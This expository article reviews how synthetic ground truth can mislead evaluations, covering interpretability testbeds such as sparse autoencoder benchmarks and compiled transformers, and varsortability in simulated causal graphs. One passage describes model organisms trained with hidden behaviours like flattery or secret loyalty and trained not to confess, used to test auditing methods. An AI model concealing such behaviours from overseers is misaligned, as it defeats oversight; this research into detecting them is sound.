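# Ways synthetic ground truth misleads, and which of them affect interpretability testbeds

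## Synthetic ground truth and the testbeds of interpretability

Ground truth is the correct answer against which researchers score a method's output. It is synthetic when the researchers build the answer into the data themselves. They write a program, called a generator or simulator, that produces data together with the answer, then give the method only the data and compare its output with the answer. Research on causal discovery (inferring from measurements which variables influence which) and on learning representations of images relies heavily on such tests, because with real data someone would first have to find the answer by other means, and often nobody can.

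A recurring problem with synthetic ground truth is that a method can score well because of some accident in how the data was made, and such a score is weak evidence of how the method would perform on natural data. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks, is especially vulnerable to this problem because it has hardly any other ground truth. A testbed in this field is a model or dataset with a known answer, which researchers use to check whether an interpretability method finds that answer.

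### What nobody knows about a trained model

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. Testing is the problem, because a trained language model has no known correct answer for either the parts or their roles.

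At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activation vector. A feature is a property that the network represents, usually modelled as a direction in the space of these vectors. In this model, the directions of active features add together, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Researchers have not settled on a more exact definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. It is hard to say which features a model has partly because there is no agreement on what counts as one.

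Superposition makes the search harder. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, by using directions that are not orthogonal. This is possible because a 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, but vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. As a result, each active feature looks a little like several others, and individual neurons need not correspond to anything in particular.

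The roles of the parts are just as obscure. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given computation; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as a set of nodes and edges in the computation graph, where nodes are typically attention heads or whole sub-layers and edges stand for the flow of information between them. With the true circuit in hand one could count how many of its edges a method found and how many false ones it added. Without it, researchers fall back on faithfulness, the degree to which a proposed circuit $\mathcal{C}$ reproduces the behaviour of the full network $\mathcal{N}$ when they overwrite the activity of everything else:

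$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the network prefers one answer over another, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component overwritten. A value of 1 means that the circuit and the whole network show the same preference, but the circuit may still be the wrong one, because a network may contain redundant routes to the same output. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that a protocol for checking circuits must itself be checked against true circuits, which nobody has for the models of interest.

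Methods that look for features are in the same position. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) notes that the field ranks them by proxies, such as how well a simple classifier can read a concept off a few of the features they find. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) separate four things that such proxies tend to mix: whether a method recovers the existing structure, whether its features have a meaning that holds up on new inputs, whether they take part in the model's computation, and whether they are useful for some task. The definitions do not imply one another. Comparing a method's output with a known set of directions tests only recovery, and is possible only in synthetic studies.

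Synthetic ground truth can describe either the data or the network trained on it, and the two may not match. An experimenter can generate data in which only two of ten inputs determine the label, train a network on it, and then fault an explanation method for pointing at a third input, even though the network may have used that input. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticizes several earlier tests of explanation methods for fixing the right answer independently of the model being explained. Interpretability testbeds differ in whether they supply ground truth about the data or about the network.

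### From generator to claim

In a test on synthetic data, a generator produces *data* and an answer, a *method* works on the data, a *metric* scores the method's output against the answer, and someone uses the score to make a *claim* about real models. The metric cannot justify that last step, which requires an argument that the synthetic case resembles the real one in the respects that matter.

A bad score on a synthetic testbed is much stronger evidence of how a method will perform on a language model than a good score is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call *SynthSAEBench*, their synthetic benchmark for feature-finding methods, a lower-bound test because a method that fails where its own assumptions hold by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. Gupta and colleagues reason in the same way about circuits. This reasoning is fair, though a method could in principle depend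 on some property of real networks that the testbed lacks, and then it would fail the easy test and pass the hard one. The inference from a good score can go wrong at every step.

The process that generates synthetic data may leave a regularity that gives away the answer. In data simulated from causal graphs, for instance, a variable's variance can reveal its place in the causal order, a property called varsortability. A method that picks up the regularity scores well, and the score is calculated correctly, but it measures the method's ability to use a regularity that real data do not have.

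Synthetic ground truth can mislead when the generator and the method share an assumption. If the generator builds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, and the method describes each vector the same way, a good score shows that the method can solve the problem it was designed for. It doesn't show whether activations in language models have this structure.

The metric can also mislead when the planted answer is not identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine it uniquely. Several answers then fit equally well, but the metric counts only the planted one as correct. This can raise a method's score, but it can also lower it by penalizing a perfectly good description.

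Synthetic ground truth can also mislead because of what the generator leaves out. Real data contain nuisance structure, meaning structure that is not the target of study but can mislead a method. A generator contains only the nuisances that someone thought of. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this limit in their own benchmark and write of "unknown unknowns" in real networks. The score is still valid for the synthetic data, but the omission becomes a problem when someone assumes the score also holds for a model where the missing nuisances are present.

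Leakage occurs when information that would not be available in the intended use reaches a method or its evaluation. For example, a developer might tune a method by checking how closely its output matches the planted directions. The reported score then describes how the method performs with access to the answer, which nobody will have when applying it to a language model.

The remaining failure arises when the developers of a method also build the benchmark. They choose the generator's settings, the metric, and how much effort goes into tuning the competing methods. These choices can favor their own method even if nobody cheats, because someone who has spent a year making a method good at one thing will naturally believe that a benchmark should measure that thing.

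### Testbeds in which the features are known

The oldest and smallest of the testbeds described here is the toy superposition model of Elhage and colleagues. Having no ground truth for features, they wrote the properties that they believed features to have into synthetic data. An input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each one a feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into $m$ hidden dimensions, typically far fewer than $n$, and then tries to restore it:

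$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The smallest example of superposition has two features and one hidden dimension, with $W = [1, -1]$ and no bias. The hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is active, the network reconstructs it exactly and outputs zero for the other. If both are active, they interfere, and if they are equal, both outputs are zero. Superposition therefore helps only when features rarely occur together, which is why sparsity matters so much in this model.

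The experimenter here knows the value of every input feature and, after training, the direction of each one, which is column $W_i$ of the weight matrix for feature $i$. The experimenter does not choose which features the network keeps, and has to inspect the trained weights to find out. If a column's length is near zero, the network has dropped that feature.

Researchers still use the toy model, with changes. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features equal importance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) uses 100 features and 20 hidden units, on the grounds that superposition can be measured exactly in the toy model but not in a real one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to test a method that splits up a network's weights rather than its activations, and says that the true mechanisms "should be" a set of matrices, each holding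 one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. As "should be" suggests, this list is an inference, though a reasonable one, about how a trained network uses its weights. It is therefore a weaker sort of ground truth than the input features, which are true because someone sampled them.

Most methods that people test on known features are sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, it takes a vector $a$ with $D$ entries, computes $L$ hidden values $f$, called latents, and rebuilds the vector from them:

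$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(a - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is ReLU or a similar function, and sets most latents to zero. Column $w_j$ of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction for latent $j$. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents; in the standard version $\mathcal{S}$ is the sum of the absolute values of $f$, while TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents. The third, which some versions omit, stops latents from becoming permanently inactive. No term refers to true features. Researchers hope that a network that reconstructs activations from few latents will find them, and a testbed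 makes it possible to check whether it does.

Four numbers recur in these tests. Two of them need no ground truth, and researchers compute them on real language models as well. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input; for planted features it is the average number of features active. Explained variance is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

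$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

The other two compare an SAE with planted features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) asks whether the learned directions point the right way. One computes the absolute cosine similarity between every learned direction $w_j$ and every planted direction $d_i$ (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular), finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total, and averages over the matched pairs:

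$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{matching}} \lvert w_j^{\top} d_i \rvert$$

$L$ is the number of latents and $N$ is the number of planted features. Suppose, for example, that the planted features are the three axes of ordinary space ($N = 3$) and the SAE has two latents ($L = 2$).

| Learned direction | Similarity to $d_1$ | Similarity to $d_2$ | Similarity to $d_3$ |
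|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1 = (0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0)$ | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| $w_2 = (0.96,\ 0.28,\ 0)$ | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |

Both latents resemble $d_1$ most, but only one can be matched to it. Matching the first latent to $d_1$ and the second to $d_2$ gives 0.80 + 0.28 = 1.08. Swapping them gives 0.60 + 0.96 = 1.56, the highest possible total, so the MCC is 1.56 / 2 = 0.78. Both latents miss $d_3$ completely, but this doesn't lower the score because the MCC averages over only the two matched pairs.

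F1 measures how accurately a latent's firing detects its planted feature. It combines precision, the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall, the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a feature appears on 80 inputs and a latent fires on 50, 40 of them correctly. The latent has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score each latent against the planted feature it most resembles, then average F1 over latents. In the earlier two-latent example, both latents would therefore count as detectors of $d_1$, and both might score well. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) instead matches latents and features one to one, allowing only positive similarities,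 and averages F1 over the planted features. The two procedures can give the same SAE different F1 scores, so scores from different studies are not automatically comparable.

SynthSAEBench itself is the main example of a planted-feature benchmark. Its standard version has 16,384 planted directions in 768 dimensions, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. For each sample the generator draws which features fire and how strongly, and adds them up:

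$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,d_i + b$$

Here the experimenter knows every direction and, for each sample, which features are active and their strengths $c_i$. No other family of testbeds offers as much information about features at scale. But the vector $a$ does not come from a language model, and nothing computes the features upstream or uses them downstream, so the benchmark cannot be used to study circuits. The recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, on the reasoning that SAEs for language models are also always too narrow, so three quarters of the planted features are unmatched in every MCC by design.

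### Testbeds in which the circuit is known

A compiled transformer is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, whose weights a compiler has written from a known program, without any training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compiler that most later work uses. It starts from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One of the paper's programs computes, at each position of a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. In the compiled network, one sub-layer marks which tokens are x, a later attention head averages the marks, and the remaining sub-layers do nothing. The experimenter therefore knows the algorithm, the component that carries out each step, and the place where the network stores each intermediate result. Of all the testbeds, this one has the most complete ground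 truth about a network. Lindner and colleagues say that such models are not necessarily realistic, and claim only that training could in principle produce weights like these.

Gupta and colleagues wanted networks with known circuits and more natural weights. They trained semi-synthetic transformers by gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure, while constraining each network to implement a given circuit. The constraint uses interchange interventions, which run the network on one input but replace a component's activity with what it would have been on another input. If the component belongs to the circuit, the output should change just as the intended algorithm dictates; otherwise, it should not change. They trained their main models until both conditions held on every validation example.

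The ground truth here is a statement about interventions, and it has several limits. It covers only inputs from the task's own distribution. It allows components outside the circuit to make a constant contribution to the output. It assigns roles to whole attention heads and sub-layers, not to directions within them. In the one model that imitates a circuit from the research literature (for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to ..."), each node of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer. The guarantee also comes from one kind of intervention, so it does not cover methods that disturb the network in other ways. InterpBench contains 86 such transformers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses them to grade explanations of what components do, whereas earlier benchmarks graded only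 their location, and it limits its ground truth to this controlled setting.

### Testbeds in which the behaviour is known

A model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour so that they can test methods for finding it. (Sharkey and colleagues also use the term for a standard network that many groups study.) *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an August 2023 post from researchers at Anthropic, argued for building them because there was almost no strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as models that deceive their overseers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a large current set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained some models on conversations that display the behaviour and others on documents that describe it, then trained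 all of them not to confess.

Here the experimenter knows the least about the network's internals. The training data and the intended behaviour are known, but how the network produces that behaviour is as obscure as in any other language model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Pando* about their own organisms, which they trained to answer yes or no by following a small decision tree over ten named fields. The tree determines exactly which fields decide the answer, but the paper does not claim that the network stores anything like a tree.

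Even the behaviour needs checking, because training a model towards a behaviour does not guarantee it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, call for measuring how often the model shows the behaviour both on prompts that contain its trigger and on matched prompts with the trigger removed, since a model that misbehaves on everything has not learned the planted rule. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set two criteria in advance for thirteen AuditBench models. The behaviour had to appear in more than half of the responses to trigger prompts, and the margin over an ordinary model had to exceed 20 percentage points even at the low end of its confidence interval. Seven of the thirteen passed. The labels on the other six record only the intended behaviour and are not safe to use as ground truth, at least under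 those prompts.

### Documented, possible, excluded

Testbeds differ so much in what they fix that a failure that ruins one may be harmless in another, so each failure must be judged separately in each testbed. A failure is *documented* if an experiment has shown it in that testbed, *possible* if the construction allows it but nobody has tested for it, and *excluded* if the construction rules it out. For example, the basic toy superposition model draws each feature independently, so no method can exploit correlations between planted features, and that failure is excluded. SynthSAEBench plants correlations on purpose, so whether methods exploit them there remains open until someone runs the experiment.

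"Possible" is the easiest verdict to misread. It means that the failure hasn't been tested for, so it may turn out to be severe or absent. Verdicts also may not hold when the settings change. For example, the verdict that rules out a failure in the toy model no longer applies if the model's features are correlated.

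## Simulated causal graphs that give away their own order

Causal discovery has an unusually well-documented example of simulated data that contain an accidental clue to the answer. Researchers in this field try to find which variables cause which others, such as which proteins in a cell regulate which others. They write the answer as a directed acyclic graph, which has a node for each variable, an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and no path along the arrows that returns to its start. A causal order is a list of the variables in which every cause comes before its effects. Finding this order is most of the difficulty, because given a correct order and enough data, sparse regression of each variable on the ones before it recovers the arrows.

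Even three variables can be hard to order. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$, the outer variables are correlated, but holding $X_2$ fixed removes the correlation. The same is true of the reversed chain and of the fork $X_1 \leftarrow X_2 \to X_3$. Graphs that imply the same independencies form a Markov equivalence class. When effects are linear and the noise is Gaussian with unknown variances, data can narrow the graph down to a class, but the directions that differ within the class are not identifiable. Extra assumptions can settle them, such as equal noise variance across variables.

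### The standard recipe

Many researchers who simulate data to test causal discovery methods follow nearly the same recipe. They draw a random graph. They then draw a weight for each arrow independently, typically between 0.5 and 2 with a random sign, staying away from zero so that no effect is too weak to detect. Finally, they compute each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes, or parents, plus independent noise:

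$$X_j = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{pa}(j)} w_{ij}\,X_i + N_j$$

This is a linear additive noise model. No step of the recipe mentions the causal order, but the order affects the variances. If one substitutes the equation into itself until only noise terms remain, each variable turns out to be a weighted sum of its own noise and the noise of all its ancestors (its causes, their causes and so on). The noise terms are independent, so their variances add:

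$$\mathrm{Var}(X_j) = \mathrm{Var}(N_j) + \sum_{a \in \mathrm{an}(j)} c_{aj}^2\,\mathrm{Var}(N_a)$$

To get $c_{aj}$, one multiplies the weights along each directed path from $a$ to $j$ and adds the products. Because $c_{aj}$ is squared, an ancestor can only add variance, and variables late in the order have more ancestors, so variance tends to grow along the order. Weights below 1 in magnitude can prevent this growth by shrinking what they pass on. Two paths with opposite signs can also cancel, but close cancellation is unlikely when the weights are drawn independently.

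For a variable with a single parent, the formula reduces to $\mathrm{Var}(X_j) = w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i) + \mathrm{Var}(N_j)$. The effect has more variance than its cause whenever $(1 - w^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i) < \mathrm{Var}(N_j)$. This always holds when the weight's absolute value exceeds 1, as it does for two thirds of the weights in the usual range. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) calculated that the probability of the effect having more variance rises above 0.93 if the cause has no causes of its own and the standard deviations of the noise also come from the range 0.5 to 2.

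### Varsortability

Reisach and colleagues introduced varsortability to measure how closely the order of increasing variance agrees with the causal order:

$$v = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d-1} \sum_{(i \to j) \in E^k} \mathrm{inc}\big(\mathrm{Var}(X_i), \mathrm{Var}(X_j)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{d-1} \sum_{(i \to j) \in E^k} 1}$$

Here $d$ is the number of variables, and $E^k$ contains every pair $(i, j)$ with a directed path of $k$ arrows from $i$ to $j$. The function $\mathrm{inc}(a, b)$ is 1 if $a < b$, ½ if $a = b$ and 0 if $a > b$. An overall score of 1 means sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means sorting by variance gives the reverse of a causal order.

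Suppose both weights in the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ are 1.5 and all noise has variance 1. Then $X_1$ has variance 1, $X_2$ has variance $2.25 \times 1 + 1 = 3.25$, and $X_3$ has variance $2.25 \times 3.25 + 1 \approx 8.31$. In all three pairs, the later variable has the larger variance, so varsortability is 1. The correlation between successive variables also rises, from 0.83 for the first pair to 0.94 for the second.

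Suppose $X_1$ is a length in yards, and someone records it in feet. Every value triples, so its variance becomes 9, the largest of the three. The weight from $X_1$ to $X_2$ falls to 0.5 to compensate. Nothing about the causal system has changed, but two of the three pairs are now in the wrong order, and varsortability drops from 1 to ⅓. The correlations stay at 0.83 and 0.94 because they do not depend on units.

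### A baseline that only sorts

In simulations with weights from ±(0.5, 2) and graphs of 10 to 50 variables, Reisach and colleagues found that varsortability averaged above 0.94. It averaged above 0.71 in commonly used non-linear models. To find out how much this was worth, they wrote a deliberately simple method called sortnregress, which has two steps:

1. Sort the variables by increasing variance.
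2. Regress each variable on all those before it, using a sparse regression (one that sets weak coefficients to zero), and draw an arrow for each coefficient that survives.

The paper compared sortnregress with NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-regarded methods that search for the graph by gradient descent on a matrix of weights, with a penalty or constraint to exclude cycles. On the raw simulated data, sortnregress did about as well as both methods on two scores: how many arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to reach the true graph, and how many predictions about interventions the recovered graph would get wrong.

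Reisach and colleagues then standardized the same data, rescaling every variable to variance 1. Varsortability is ½ by definition on such data, and sortnregress amounts to regression in a random order. NOTEARS got far worse, as did GOLEM-EV, the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances. Standardizing can make a graph unidentifiable, so some loss was expected, but the methods also failed to find the correct Markov equivalence class, which remains identifiable. A greedy search that adds whichever arrow most reduces the squared error failed in the same way. This suggests that the problem lies at least partly in the squared-error criterion and is not specific to gradient descent.

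In a separate experiment on 10-variable graphs, sortnregress was no better than a random order when varsortability was between 0.33 and 0.66, and significantly better above that. Ordinary draws kept producing high varsortability, even with weights between 0.1 and 0.5, so the researchers had to discard many simulated models to get enough with lower values.

A similar clue had already helped entrants in Causality 4 Climate, a competition at the 2019 NeurIPS machine-learning conference to find causal links in time series. Ordinary regression on the raw data beat dedicated causal discovery algorithms. The winners, Weichwald and colleagues, suggested that large regression coefficients may be a better guide to causal links in practice than small p-values. The chain shows why this would work on varsortable data. Regressing $X_2$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1.5, but regressing $X_1$ on $X_2$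 gives only 0.46, because the coefficient depends on the ratio of the two standard deviations. The p-value is the same in both directions. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (Herman, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's data as strongly varsortable and points out that the winners' advice holds only if real data are too.

### How the methods came to use variance

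NOTEARS sorts by variance as an unintended effect of what it minimizes, which is the squared error left when each variable is predicted from its parents, summed over all variables. This sum depends on the variables' units. For two variables, it is always lower when the arrow points to the variable with more variance. For the first two variables of the chain, the correct arrow leaves an error of 1 for $X_1$, which has no parent, and 1 for $X_2$, a total of 2. The reversed arrow leaves 3.25 for $X_2$ and 0.31 for $X_1$, a total of 3.56, so NOTEARS picks the correct arrow. With $X_1$ in feet, the total is 10 for the correct arrow and about 6.02 for the reversed one, so it picks the wrong arrow. After standardizing, both totals are 1.31.

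This comparison concerns the finished graph. Reisach and colleagues also tried to explain how the search gets there. With the data in a matrix $\mathbf{X}$ and the current weights in a matrix $W$, the gradient of the squared error is proportional to

$$-\,\mathbf{X}^{\top}(\mathbf{X} - \mathbf{X}W)$$

The search starts from the empty graph, $W = 0$, where this expression is symmetric, so the first step changes an arrow and its reverse equally. After a small step, the variables with the most variance still have the most unexplained variance, so the gradient tends to be larger for arrows that point to them. Because cycles are banned, one arrow of each opposing pair must be removed, and removing the one that points to the lower-variance variable increases the loss less. If variance increases along the causal order, the remaining arrow is usually the correct one.

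GOLEM-NV, the version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances, divides each variable's column of the gradient by that variable's unexplained variance. This makes the first steps larger for arrows that point to low-variance variables, which is usually the wrong direction in varsortable data. The explanation therefore predicts that GOLEM-NV will improve when the data are standardized, and it did. This is good evidence for the explanation, since a general loss of information would have hurt both versions.

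The paper conjectures that the first few gradient steps largely determine the final graph, and it describes its argument about unexplained variance as heuristic. That argument fits GOLEM, which takes small steps, better than NOTEARS, which sets the length of its first step to reduce the error as much as possible. A step of that length can reverse the order of the unexplained variances.

Later work suggests that variance doesn't fully explain why NOTEARS does so much worse on standardized data. In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) built models with a varsortability of 0.99 but with the noise variances that standardizing implies, which become very small late in the causal order. NOTEARS did worse on these than on equally varsortable models with less extreme noise, so the noise may be partly responsible for the drop. Andrews and Kummerfeld (2024),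 in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery*, propose thresholding as another cause. Methods of this kind usually discard any arrow with an estimated weight below 0.3, which in standardized models rules out more than half of the true arrows. Thresholding can't explain the whole drop, because Reisach and colleagues tried a wide range of thresholds, including the most favorable one for each dataset, and the gap between raw and standardized data remained.

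### What standardizing leaves behind

Standardizing the variables, a simple fix that many researchers adopted, doesn't remove the rising correlations. Reisach and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that a chain can be oriented by assuming that correlations between neighbors grow in the causal direction. With weights from ±(0.5, 2), this rule oriented 73% of standardized three-variable chains correctly, 87% of five-variable chains and 97% of ten-variable chains. Sorting by variance got about half of them right, as expected by chance. Without information about the weights or noise, the two directions of a Gaussian chain are indistinguishable, so the rule works only because of how the simulation draws its parameters.

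Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023) turned this observation into a general measure in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*. In the standard recipe, total variance grows along the order while the noise keeps coming from the same distribution. The share of a variable's variance that its causes explain therefore tends to grow as well. One can't compute this share without knowing the causes, so the paper uses a substitute, the coefficient of determination $R^2$, which is the share of a variable's variance that a regression on *all* the other variables explains:

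$$R^2_j = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid \text{all other variables}]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}$$

$R^2$-sortability uses the varsortability formula with $R^2$ in place of variance. Changing units does not affect it, and neither does standardizing. For the chain, the three quantities are:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 3.25 | 8.31 |
| Share of variance explained by causes | 0 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
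| $R^2$ from all other variables | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The share of variance explained by causes rises along the whole chain, but $R^2$ falls from $X_2$ to $X_3$ because $X_2$ has a neighbor on each side to predict it and $X_3$ has only one. One of the three pairs is therefore in the wrong order, and $R^2$-sortability is ⅔. The distortion matters less in longer chains. With five variables and the same weights, the values of $R^2$ are 0.69, 0.91, 0.96, 0.984 and 0.978, so only the last two are in the wrong order, and $R^2$-sortability is 0.9.

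The matching baseline, $R^2$-SortnRegress, sorts by $R^2$ and then runs the same regressions as before. The 2023 paper tested it on 1,000 standardized models with 20 variables and 40 arrows each. Half had Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every possible arrow is equally likely, and half had scale-free graphs, in which a few variables have many arrows. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with $R^2$-sortability close to 1, the baseline beat the PC algorithm, a classic method that tests for independencies, and matched or beat FGES, a widely used search over equivalence classes. On scale-free graphs, it beat both at all but the lowest levels of $R^2$-sortability.

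The pattern's strength depends heavily on the weights. For long chains, Reisach and colleagues proved that if the average of $\log|w|$ is positive, variance grows without limit and the $R^2$ of the last variable approaches 1. The usual weight range of 0.5 to 2 meets this condition, with an average of about 0.16. In standardized data from such a chain, each late variable is nearly a copy of the one before it. A positive average is sufficient but not necessary for a usable clue. The 1,000 test models had weights between 0.5 and 1, for which the average is about −0.31, and many of them still had $R^2$-sortability well above 0.5.

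Ormaniec and colleagues studied standardized data from graphs that have no loops even when the direction of the arrows is ignored, with equal noise variances and weights larger than 1 in size. They proved that someone who knows these facts and the equivalence class can orient all but at most one of the arrows in each connected part that the class leaves undirected. In the chain, the reversed order is impossible because its correlations would have to grow towards $X_1$, and they shrink. The fork is still possible, so only the arrow between $X_1$ and $X_2$ remains in doubt. Knowing that the recipe never draws weights above 2 rules out the fork too, because the fork would need a weight of 2.7 to produce a correlation of 0.94.

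### Repaired generators

Early fixes rescaled the weights to stop variance from growing. One, by Squires and colleagues, makes causes and noise each contribute half the variance of every variable that has parents. According to Herman and colleagues, this removes varsortability but leaves $R^2$-sortability about as strong as under the standard recipe, in the opposite direction. A method that sorted by *decreasing* $R^2$ could exploit this data just as well.

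Ormaniec and colleagues moved the standardizing inside the generator. Their internally standardized models rescale each variable to variance 1 *before* computing its effects:

$$x_i = f_i(\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{pa}(i)}, \varepsilon_i), \qquad \tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}}$$

In the chain, $X_3$ now receives an input with variance 1 instead of 3.25, so both correlations are 0.83. The $R^2$ values are 0.69, 0.82 and 0.69, which makes $R^2$-sortability exactly 0.5. The paper proves that, for loop-free graphs with Gaussian noise of equal variance, the data no longer distinguish between members of an equivalence class, even for someone who knows the sizes of the weights. The proof does not extend to all graphs. The researchers measured an $R^2$-sortability close to 0.5 on commonly used sparse graphs, but Herman and colleagues found that it reverses on denser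 ones. They also object that the ratio of a weight to the noise still stays within the range from which the weights were drawn, usually 0.5 to 2.

Andrews and Kummerfeld draw the correlations first and derive the weights from them. Their DAG-adapted onion method builds a correlation matrix one variable at a time, so that every matrix compatible with the graph is equally likely. It has no settings that could be tuned to favor a particular algorithm. Some $R^2$-sortability remains. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 20 variables, the rank correlation between $R^2$ and causal position was 0.26 in absolute value, against 0.86 for the standard recipe. Andrews and Kummerfeld suggest that the graphs themselves may cause some of the remaining sortability. They acknowledge that the resulting models may not resemble any real causal system, and the method does not cover feedback, hidden common causes or time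 series.

The two groups disagree about whether the onion method removes varsortability. Andrews and Kummerfeld say it must, since every variable has variance 1. Herman and colleagues measured strong *reverse* varsortability in data from the same method. Chance variation in finite samples can't explain this, because if two jointly Gaussian variables have the same true variance, either is equally likely to have the larger sample variance, so no consistent direction should appear. Herman and colleagues' data therefore probably did not have equal variances, perhaps because the implementations differed.

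In 2025, Herman and colleagues proposed a generator designed to meet three requirements. It should be *unitless*, meaning every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. It should be *Markov-consistent*, meaning the distribution of a variable's weights and noise depends only on its number of parents, apart from an overall scaling. It should be *unrestricted*, meaning the ratio between a parent's contribution and the noise can take any positive value. For a variable with $n$ parents, the algorithm draws the $n$ weights as a random point inside an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1, sets the noise variance so that the variable would have variance 1 if its parents were independent, and then rescales the weights and noise to account for the parents' correlations.

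This generator has neutral varsortability on average but mildly reversed $R^2$-sortability, which its authors defend as realistic. The noise in an effect limits how well its causes can predict it. But a cause with many effects can be predicted almost perfectly from enough of them, because each carries independent information about it. Causes should therefore tend to have slightly higher $R^2$ than effects in any system of this kind. The argument is sound for the small graphs they analyze, but it depends on how many causes and effects variables have in practice, which nobody knows in general.

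| Generator | Varsortability | $R^2$-sortability | Other traces and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | High | High | Links become nearly deterministic late in the order |
| Standard recipe, then standardized | 0.5 | High, unchanged | Same near-determinism |
| Internally standardized | 0.5 | About 0.5 on sparse graphs, reversed on dense ones | Limited ratio of weight to noise |
| DAG-adapted onion | 0.5 by design, reversed in one test | Weak, varies with the graph | Many weak arrows |
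| Unitless (2025) | 0.5 on average | Mildly reversed | Time-series version is slightly $R^2$-sortable |

Herman and colleagues ran several discovery methods on data from the standard generator and from each repaired one. NOTEARS scored far higher than most others on the standard data but lost much of that score on every repaired version. BOSS, which searches over possible orders, did notably worse on the unitless data than on any other repaired data, even though the unitless and internally standardized models have similar sortability. Other properties of a generator, such as the allowed range of weights, must therefore also affect the scores, so removing the two known clues does not make a simulation neutral.

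### Sortability in real data

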